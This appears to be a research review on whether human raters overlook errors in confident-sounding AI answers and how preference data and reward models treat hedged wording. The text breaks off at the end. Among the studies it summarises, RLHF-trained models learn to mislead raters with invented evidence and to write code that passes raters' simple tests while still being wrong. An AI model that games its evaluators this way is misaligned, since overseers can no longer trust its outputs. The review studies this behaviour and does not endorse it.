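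The studies also asked different questions. A reader can find an author pompous and still believe every claim, or find an explanation satisfying without checking whether it is true. Only Hosking's raters had to mark factual errors, and technical wording doesn't necessarily stop a rater from looking up a false claim. If someone writes that Luganville is the "administrative seat" of Vanuatu, a rater can still find the mistake by looking up the country's capital. Looking things up won't show that an explanation is circular, though, and Hosking's rating form had no question about whether an explanation explained anything.

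## Which errors do raters miss, and which raters miss them?

Raters miss false claims more than other errors, and every kind of rater tested misses some. Expertise seems to help raters mainly with errors they can recognize without looking anything up. Time and tools help too, but programmers who could search the web and run code still overlooked about four in ten of ChatGPT's wrong answers in 2023. Only Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers, so only their results can link particular kinds of error to assertiveness. The other studies measure how often people miss errors in ordinary model prose.

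### Errors other than false claims

In the tone experiment, raters reported the fewest factuality errors in the authoritative answers, where the experts found the most. The form also asked about misstatements of the request or source text (inconsistency), repetition, self-contradiction, irrelevant material, and ignored formatting or length requirements. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked.

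| Error | Cautious answers, raters | Cautious answers, experts | Authoritative answers, raters | Authoritative answers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Repetition | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Contradiction | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Relevance | 14.6% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Formatting | 9.0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Inconsistency errors follow the same pattern as factuality errors. Raters reported them less than a third as often in the authoritative answers, although experts found them slightly more often there (11 in 57 answers against 7 in 48, with counts inferred from the percentages). The gap between raters and experts widened by 10.7 percentage points, but the 95% margin is about 15 points either way because experts checked so few answers. The 5.9-point drop in raters' reports is more certain, with a margin of about 4 points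 either way.

The results for repetition are in the same direction but are based on very few answers. Experts marked repetition in two cautious answers and six authoritative ones. The gap widened by 7.4 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

Hosking and colleagues write that tone had no significant effect on raters' estimates of contradiction, relevance or formatting errors. They presumably mean that it had no significant effect on the gap between raters and experts, because raters' reports of irrelevant material fell from 14.6% to 3.9% and the experts' fell almost as far. So raters who missed most of the false claims noticed irrelevant material about as often as the experts did, which suggests that they were reading the answers.

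### Does the effort of checking explain the pattern?

To check a fact, a rater has to look it up in an outside source. The rater can find an inconsistency by rereading the request, though that may be a whole news article, and irrelevant material is often obvious at a glance. Raters who want to save effort should therefore miss factuality errors most often and irrelevance least often.

In the baseline answers, which were written without any instruction about tone, raters reported factuality errors at 21% of the experts' rate and inconsistency errors at 33%, but repetition and irrelevance at just over 60%.

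The effort of checking is a weaker explanation for the effect of tone. A confident tone might persuade raters that a search isn't worth the trouble, but they don't need to search to notice repetition. Yet between the cautious and the authoritative answers, raters' reports of repetition fell from 55% of the experts' rate to 11%, and their reports of inconsistency fell from 58% to 13%. Both drops were nearly as steep as the one for factuality.

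A broader idea of effort might also explain the result for repetition, because noticing repetition requires readers to pay close attention and remember what came earlier. If people skim text that sounds competent, they could overlook repeated points as well as false claims and still notice that an answer is off topic. Raters may also tolerate repetition in persuasive writing, since advertisements repeat their selling points on purpose. But experts marked only eight answers for repetition across both conditions, so the result could also be due to chance.

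### Answers to the wrong question

A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect the marks for specific errors. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this in their first experiment, which did not vary tone. As an attention check, they included some answers that the same model had written for other requests. For example, a rater might see a request to summarize a news article with two answers below it, one of them a recipe.

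An answer paired with a different request deserves a bad mark for relevance, and it misrepresents the request. But its facts are as true as they were under the original request, and it contradicts itself no more than before. The instructions told raters to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", but raters still reported more factuality errors and contradictions in the mismatched answers. They did not give worse marks for repetition, refusal or formatting.

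The researchers suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer and then assume that a bad one contains more errors. But the factuality marks may have been reasonable. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a lamp, "It holds 1.7 litres" is true of the kettle but false of the lamp, so a rater could mark it as false. The extra contradictions are harder to explain this way, unless raters misread the question as asking whether the answer contradicted the request.

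This supports the suspicion that the cautious answers in the tone experiment drew false alarms because they made a poor first impression. The test doesn't show that a good impression hides real errors, although that seems plausible. It also doesn't help explain the result for repetition, because a bad impression didn't change raters' marks for it.

Checking for specific errors also influences raters' overall scores. Raters who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that reflected almost every type of error more closely than the scores of people who judged only quality.

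### How far did raters agree?

To measure agreement, Hosking and colleagues collected five extra ratings for each of 200 pairs of answers. They used AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. It was 0.64 for factuality and 0.94 for refusal, with the other errors in between. The researchers call these scores good and attribute the difference to the effort of checking facts.

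The 0.64 is less reassuring than it looks, because AC1 can be high when raters seldom mark an error. For a yes-or-no question,

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $p_a$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, $\pi$ is the share of all ratings that report an error, and $p_e$ is the correction for chance. Suppose that raters ignore the answers and report a factuality error 15% of the time at random. Two of them will agree on $0.15^2 + 0.85^2$, or 74.5%, of answers. The correction is 0.255, so AC1 comes to 0.66.

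Random marks at that rate would also produce a recorded error in about 6% of answers under the majority rule for four raters, and the published factuality error rates in this experiment average 6.0%. For refusals, which raters recorded in 1.9% of answers, the same calculation gives an AC1 of about 0.83 for random marks, well below the actual 0.94.

Raters clearly agreed on which answers were refusals, but the published figures don't show that they agreed on which answers contained false claims. The 200 pairs may have contained more errors than the full set, in which case the comparison with random marks would understate the raters' agreement. Still, a developer could not safely rely on one person's factuality mark from this experiment to decide whether an answer was true.

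### Lay raters and experts

A study with planted errors suggests that more careful or knowledgeable people do better when the errors are serious. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several versions and edited the results by hand. Some versions contained minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers. Others contained major ones, such as the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Still others were correct but contained language mistakes. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

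The ordinary raters were 377 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who chose the better of two answers or called a tie. Twenty "experts" did the same for a sample of 200 comparisons. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the topics, and spent about two minutes on each comparison.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score:

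$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the first answer's lead in rating points, and $E$ is the share of comparisons it should win, with a tie counting as half a win. The table gives this formula's predictions for a correct answer of about 100 words against the flawed versions.

| Opponent of the correct long answer | Expected score, ordinary raters | Expected score, experts |
|---|---|---|
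| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 61% | 58% |
| Correct facts, half the length | 67% | 68% |

Ordinary raters penalized a short answer more than one with several major errors, while experts did the opposite. But even experts hardly favoured the correct answer over one with a single minor error. An invented name or a wrong number often looks as plausible as the right one, so the common sense that lets raters reject advice to drink ten cups of coffee doesn't help them spot it. The experts' figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

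Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which matter here because preferences alone don't show that ordinary raters missed the errors. On accuracy, ordinary raters still scored short correct answers (963 points) almost the same as short answers with major errors (955 points). This gives the correct answers an expected score of 51% against the incorrect ones, compared with about 81% based on the experts' ratings.

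The effort of looking things up can't fully explain why raters missed major errors, because some of those errors were absurd. One answer recommended "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters who overlooked such advice were probably not reading closely, even though the form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

Medical answers are harder for lay readers to judge, even when they read closely. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answer 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors give advice. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers. The researchers then showed 96 people a mixture of doctors' and model answers without saying which were which.

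| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Readers accepted nearly nine in ten of the low-accuracy answers, but not all of those answers necessarily contained false claims. An answer could count as low accuracy because three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". The physicians' own attitudes may also have made some labels too harsh. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, knowing who had written each one, they scored the model's answers much lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference.

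Assertive wording doesn't obviously explain the readers' trust. In one published example, a patient asks whether lung surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor begins with a flat "No", while the model writes that surgery may help but that this is "not guaranteed". Some of the doctors' published answers are abrupt or full of typing mistakes, so readers may have responded to polish. The groups of answers didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, but readers found the model's answers easier to understand.

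The raters in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues also reported factuality errors more often in the human-written reference texts (8.3%) than in the four models' texts (4.2% to 6.9%). No experts checked the human-written texts, so it is unclear whether the human writers made more mistakes.

Medical training helps raters catch errors, but trained raters still miss many. In 2021, *Do as AI say* reported that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, and that those with less expertise in the task agreed with advice more. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones. They still accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of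 the correct ones.

Dermatologists resisted bad advice much better in a 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When the AI's advice was wrong and their own judgment was right, they kept to their judgment in 85.6% of 569 cases. But when the advice was right and they were wrong, they switched in only 10% of 1,384 cases. Their resistance was therefore partly a general reluctance to change their minds, which protects only people who were right to begin with. It doesn't protect a rater who reads a model's answer before forming a view, because that rater has no earlier judgment to keep.

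All three clinical studies concerned advice about a patient, so they say little about how experts mark errors in a long text.

### More time and better tools

Programmers can often test an answer instead of judging it by how it reads. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help forum. For each question, they judged one answer from a human and one from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT. In 20 minutes they each got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

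The 12 raters failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers, though with only 56 pairs of ratings, the margin of error is at least 13 points either way. All 12 ran code from at least one answer, but they tended to miss errors that they would have had to read the documentation at length or test the code fully to find. In a larger sample of 517 ChatGPT answers, the code rarely had syntax errors. It usually failed because of wrong logic or misuse of existing software, and such code can look entirely normal.

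When the researchers asked the 12 raters why they had missed errors, seven mentioned the logical explanations and the thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly linked to overlooking errors. A study this small could easily miss such a link.

Kabir and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words than the human writers and scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language. It did not use significantly more words of certainty such as "always". Its answers therefore sounded confident partly because they expressed less doubt, and people in the trivia experiments also took the absence of doubt as a sign of certainty. But ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and, on average, longer, and nobody varied one of these features while holding the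 others fixed.

More effort doesn't necessarily help if a model's errors become harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged answers from two small models before and after training meant to win human approval. In the reading task, 35 people with relevant experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

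| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

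The study did not isolate the effect of tone, because any confident wording appeared alongside other changes. After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and the programs became harder to read.

The time limits probably mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes some 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. With three minutes, raters had to search for relevant lines or rely on the model's argument. Their verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues did not try longer limits or compare raters of different skill, so they can't say how far extra time or greater skill would have reduced errors.

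The programming task also shows how a tool can fail. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, some incorrect programs passed every test raters wrote. A tool helps raters most when it finds errors they would not have thought to look for.

Web search can help people judge factual claims more accurately. *CANDY* (2025) tested people with different levels of education on 140 questions about Chinese misinformation. Help from OpenAI's GPT-4o improved their accuracy at every level. Adding web search to the model improved it further, by about four points for claims more recent than the model's training data and two for older ones. Even with both aids, people misjudged 12% to 23% of the claims, depending on their education and the age of the claim.

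A second pass by other people also finds more errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), the initial raters of medical text missed both major and minor factual errors that adjudicators later confirmed. A language model helped by suggesting further candidates for the adjudicators to consider, but it could not replace the initial raters.

In the recheck of summaries in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, a model similarly suggested errors and the researchers judged them. They told the model to suggest too many errors rather than too few, and they couldn't always tell whether a suggestion was a real error. The adjudicators of medical errors sometimes disagreed too, perhaps because such decisions take judgment, knowledge and evidence, as *Beyond Majority Vote* suggests.

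## Does human preference data favour confident answers?

In the public datasets that researchers have examined, raters chose plain answers a little more often than hedged ones, and also more often than answers with strengtheners, which declare certainty. Even a slight preference for plain answers over hedged ones could lead a reward model to rank a confident error above a hedged truth if raters seldom notice the error. However, few of the studies recorded whether the answers were true, so raters may sometimes have had good reasons to reject the hedged ones.

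### Assertiveness and quality scores

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and overall quality, so differences in assertiveness could account for about 46% of the variation in quality scores ($0.68^2$). Rated complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with overall quality, which corresponds to 28%.

Good answers may sound more assertive than bad ones, so these figures don't show that an assertive tone raises scores. The hidden instructions about tone are better evidence. The authoritative instruction led to slightly higher scores, while the cautious one led to the lowest. A cautious tone therefore seems to lower scores more than an authoritative tone raises them.

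Refusals, which the cautious instruction made far more common, probably explain part of that drop. In their first experiment, which did not vary tone, Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression to predict each answer's quality score from the errors a separate group had marked in it. Lasso sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, and each remaining weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and factuality and inconsistency errors lowered it much less. The other four types were the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs.

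People may care more about truth than the small weight for factuality errors suggests, because they can only lower an answer's score for an error they notice. The error marks were also unreliable for factuality, and random mistakes in a predictor shrink its weight. Either way, a developer who trains a model on such scores penalizes a false answer much less than a refusal.

### Hedges in four public datasets

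Quality scores from one experiment may not resemble the choices that developers use for training, so Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing summaries and the other comparing answers from WebGPT, a model that could search the web. The others were Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". They counted hedges and strengtheners in the chosen and rejected texts. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

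| Text contains | Rejected texts | Chosen texts | Share of such texts that raters chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 5.02% | 4.47% | 47.1% |
| A strengthener | 2.95% | 2.72% | 48.0% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of wording directly, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones. The researchers had expected raters to prefer strengtheners, but concluded instead that raters are biased against uncertainty.

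The comparison between hedges and strengtheners supports that conclusion, but strengtheners lost to plain text by as much as hedges did. Raters seem to like answers that make the claim without either. This is still a preference for answers that sound confident, since people in the trivia games relied on plain statements about as much as on strengthened ones.

If the 9% gap means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons and hedged texts 45.5%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives plain texts a reward lead of only about 0.18. However, the three gaps don't quite fit the formula. If plain text beats both alternatives by the same margin, the alternatives should have equal rewards and split their comparisons with each other evenly, but strengthened texts beat hedged ones. Each comparison uses different pairs of answers, so differences other than the markers probably affected the results.

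The counts have other weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues compiled their lists of 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and they warn that the scheme may need adapting for other material. A search for set phrases can count a polite suggestion as doubt about a fact. The labels in the synthetic dataset may not come from people, although the paper treats all four datasets as human judgments. Most importantly, the analysis doesn't account for whether the answers were correct.

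### Assertiveness when truthfulness is equal

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate several possible reasons for a choice. Their main interest was sycophancy, the tendency of models to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted the model

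$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice when the other features are equal.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72% correctly on the same data, so the 23 features predict choices about as well as a large model that processes the full text.

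No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthful answers also had an advantage. A post summarizing the research, also titled *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, lists both assertiveness and truthfulness as features that predict what people prefer.

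This is closer to evidence of a confound than a simple correlation is, because the regression compares answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. The regression also implies that if one answer is more truthful, the other is more assertive and nothing else differs, the more truthful answer wins with probability $\sigma(\alpha_{\text{truthful}} - \alpha_{\text{assertive}})$, which is 50% if the two weights are equal. Because truthfulness adds at most about six percentage points, the more truthful answer would win no more than about 56% of such pairs.

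The weights depend on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels, though. If GPT-4 labelled some assertive but false answers as truthful, part of the raters' preference for assertive wording would appear as a preference for truth. Random mistakes in the labels would make truthfulness look less important than it was. The regression also can't rule out that assertive answers had some other advantage that none of the 23 features captured.

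In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between true answers and convincing false ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed. To make the false answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet or other ways of checking facts.

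People tended to choose the true answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The experiment shows that people who can't look things up sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood to a correct explanation. It doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the false answers also agreed with the user and the true ones were not deliberately hedged.

### Features found in seven datasets

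Zhou and Sharma and their colleagues decided in advance which features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learned the features from the data instead. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences. The network represents each difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 described each feature based on pairs in which it was strong, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the feature in new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

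The table gives the features closest to doubt or confidence in each of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
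| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives definitive guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person instead of recommending one thing | +1 | 12% |
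| Tulu 3 | Mentions being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20 | 10% |

Two of the features in the top three rows combine doubt with a failure to answer, and the third includes disclaimers and hypotheticals, so these rows may not show a stronger dislike of doubt than Zhou and colleagues found. Someone who asks for the capital of Vanuatu gets nothing from "I'm not sure", but does get the right city from "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila". A rater could reasonably reject the first answer and accept the second.

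Only one feature, from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, describes tentative wording without any failure to answer. Raters slightly preferred the tentative answers, but this is probably noise, because ten of the dataset's 16 features had larger effects and only seven had a statistically significant link with raters' choices. Raters in the same dataset also favoured definitive guidance, but that result is hard to interpret because the alternative could be either a hedge or a refusal.

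The PRISM results go against a general preference for confidence. Participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked definite opinions, but they disliked a model's refusal to express any opinion on a controversial topic even more (−14 points). Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. In Community Alignment, where people also discussed value-related topics, answers that depended on the person's circumstances did about as well as definite recommendations.

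Reddit differs because people wrote the comments and other users voted on them. The researchers used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. The advantage of definitive answers there shows what forum readers reward, but paid raters may judge differently. In Tulu 3, the method found no feature for expressing doubt about a claim. The closest feature concerns how the model describes itself, which raters might dislike for reasons unrelated to confidence.

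We can learn little about factual questions from these results. Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness might determine most choices there. They also describe their results as correlations. The features achieved about 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Anthropic's data, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena, so most of what predicts choices in Anthropic's data remains unexplained.

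The researchers still see a risk in Anthropic's data. Raters may just have wanted a helpful answer whenever one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid expressing doubt altogether.

### How a small preference can reverse a ranking

The danger of preferring confident answers depends on how often raters notice errors. In an example with invented numbers, raters compare two answers to a question about the capital of Vanuatu, "It's Luganville" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila". Raters who notice the error choose Port Vila. Those who miss it choose the assertive answer 60% of the time because they prefer its tone.

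If a share $q$ of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins with probability

$$q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.6q$$

When 20% of raters notice the error, raters choose the correct answer 52% of the time. When 10% notice, they choose it 46% of the time, and a reward model fitted to these choices scores the wrong answer about 0.16 higher. The choices split evenly when $q$, the share of raters who notice, is $1/6$.

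More generally, if raters who miss the error choose the assertive answer with probability $a$, the correct answer wins a majority only when more than

$$\frac{a - 0.5}{a}$$

of raters notice the error. If $a$ is 54.5%, in line with the gap between plain and hedged texts, one rater in twelve is enough. If $a$ is 80%, more than three in eight have to notice.

The tone experiment suggests that real raters could be close to the turning point in the example. Individual raters in the experiment flagged an estimated 18% of the factuality errors in authoritative answers, even though their form had a question about such errors. Raters who only have to choose the better answer might notice fewer.

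Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce sycophancy, but this helps only if each rater is more likely than not to choose the correct answer. If 10% of raters notice the error, a majority vote of three independent raters picks the correct answer 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a single rater.

The example leaves out raters who reject a correct answer because it sounds unsure, and including them would make the result worse. It also leaves out the many pairs in which the assertive answer is right.

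### Could raters be right to dislike hedges?

Raters who reject hedged answers may be responding to real faults. A model may hedge because its answer is weak, and many hedges add length but no information, such as a warning to consult a professional in reply to a simple cooking question.

Hedged answers are often less accurate. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models, mostly with instructions designed to draw out expressions of confidence. The models were right in 53% of answers with strengtheners and 32% of answers with hedges. If one answer of each kind is picked at random and exactly one of the two is correct, it is the strengthened one about 71% of the time, assuming the two are independent. Raters who knew the correct answer to every question would therefore choose strengthened answers over hedged ones much more often than the raters in the public datasets did.

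The comparison is rough because the datasets contain other kinds of requests and models. But it shows that a gap of 8% or 9% doesn't prove raters are biased against doubt. They may even give too little weight to hedging as a sign of a weak answer.

To separate a justified dislike of hedges from an unjustified one, researchers would need pairs in which both answers make the same claim, only one contains a hedge, and the truth of the claim is known. The reward that best fits the choices could then have the form

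$$r = \beta_C C + \beta_H H + \beta_{HC} HC$$

where $C$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $H$ is 1 if the answer contains a hedge. A hedge changes the reward of a false claim by $\beta_H$ and that of a true claim by $\beta_H + \beta_{HC}$.

Raters who care about accuracy should prefer the hedged version of a false claim, since it is less misleading, and usually the plain version of a true one. For these raters, $\beta_H$ is positive and $\beta_H + \beta_{HC}$ is negative. For raters who dislike doubt whether or not a claim is true, both would be negative. The dataset studies can't distinguish these groups because they estimate only an average effect of hedging across true and false claims.

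The researchers could also tell half of the raters which claims are true. If the informed raters stop penalizing hedges on false claims while the others continue, the penalty comes from not knowing the facts. If the informed raters continue too, they probably dislike the wording. Empty hedges need a separate comparison between a general disclaimer and a hedge that identifies the doubtful part of the answer.

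*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes a similar approach to sycophancy, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid when grading answers from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. The answers raters preferred agreed with the user somewhat more on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The apparent preference for flattery was therefore partly a preference for correct answers. The same could be true of the preference against hedges, but nobody seems to have done the equivalent analysis.

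### Preferences made up on the spot

Raters may also have no settled preference about hedges. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often construct a judgment when asked, from whatever stands out at that moment, and that some ratings reflect no preference at all. They draw on decades of research on surveys and decisions that found small changes in wording or order can change people's answers.

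The same person sometimes gave different scores to nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, an AI training dataset. In 136 of 683 cases, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

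In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person scored a model's neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the reply could seem suitably balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. If raters judge hedges this way, their preference would depend on the instructions, the other answer on the screen and the last few examples they had read.

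If raters sometimes choose at random, the measured bias towards confident answers will be smaller than the bias in their other choices. For example, if they chose at random in a fifth of comparisons, an overall gap of nine points would mean a gap of about 11 points in the rest. But if raters choose based on whatever stands out, they could show a preference that they wouldn't express with more time or a clearer question.

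Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary how confident the answers sounded, and they studied ratings of single items. They also concede that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when the options clearly differ in quality. A choice between a true answer and a false one should be one of these comparisons, but only for raters who know which answer is true.

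## Do reward models learn to penalise expressed doubt?

Reward models penalise expressed doubt, often by enough to score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. It is less clear that they learn this from human raters, whose choices in public datasets lean only slightly against hedges. The tests on reward models are better controlled than the studies of those datasets, because researchers can score the same claim with and without a hedge and know whether it is true.

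### The same answer with and without a hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five reward models. One led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models, and three were close behind. Of these four, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and three are Skywork models, which share a training procedure but start from different language models. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

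The questions came from four sets that cover school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In front of each answer, the researchers put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Combined with right and wrong answers, this gives four kinds of reply. Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model with some ability at the task should rank them in this order:

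$$r(\text{right}) \ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged}) \ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ \ge\ r(\text{wrong})$$

In the Vanuatu example, a reward model should score an unhedged "Port Vila" highest and an unhedged "Luganville" lowest. Hedging should raise the score of a false answer and slightly lower the score of a true one, but a hedged true answer should still score above any false one.

All five models tended to score false answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. On average across the question sets, the models preferred the hedged version in 5% to 34% of pairs. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are especially believable. It preferred the hedged version 63% of the time.

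The models also scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer contained the hedge, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The published figures imply that their accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The drop in accuracy is better evidence of the penalty's size than the preference between two wrong answers is. A model could score the hedged answer lower in 95% of pairs and still penalise hedging only slightly, because any difference in score decides a comparison between otherwise identical answers. To reverse the ranking of a right and a wrong answer, the penalty has to exceed the lead that the right answer would otherwise have.

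The penalty depended little on whether a model could tell the right answer from the wrong one. Depending on the question set, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the plain version of the right answer in 93% to 100% of pairs where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and in 87% to 100% where it ranked them wrongly.

The hedge's length probably explains little of its effect, although the four newer models also give long answers lower scores. Adding about 300 words to a correct mathematics solution, which made it nearly three times as long, lowered those models' accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 points. The seven-word hedge lowered it by between 23 and 31. The OpenAssistant model gives long answers higher scores, but it still scored hedged answers lower. A bigger limitation is that the test used only one hedging phrase.

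### Finding doubt in the model and removing it

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty without retraining the models. A reward model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from the last of these lists. The researchers looked for a pattern in that list that corresponds to doubt:

1. They gave the model pairs of identical answers, one plain and one hedged, and recorded the final list of activations for each.
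2. They averaged the lists for the hedged answers, averaged those for the plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it a probe. This is the direction $p$ in which activations move when an answer contains the hedge.
3. For any new answer with activations $h$, they measured how far $h$ extends in that direction, which is the product $p^{\top}h$.
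4. They subtracted that part and let the model calculate the score from the rest:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for hedged answers and (2, 2) for plain ones. The difference is (3, 0), so $p$ is (1, 0), and the subtraction sets the first number to zero for every answer. Both averages become (0, 2), so the model can no longer penalize the average hedged answer. It also loses any other information in the first number.

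The researchers used separate examples to find the direction and to test the result. The percentages in the middle columns are averages over the four question sets, calculated from the published figures.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
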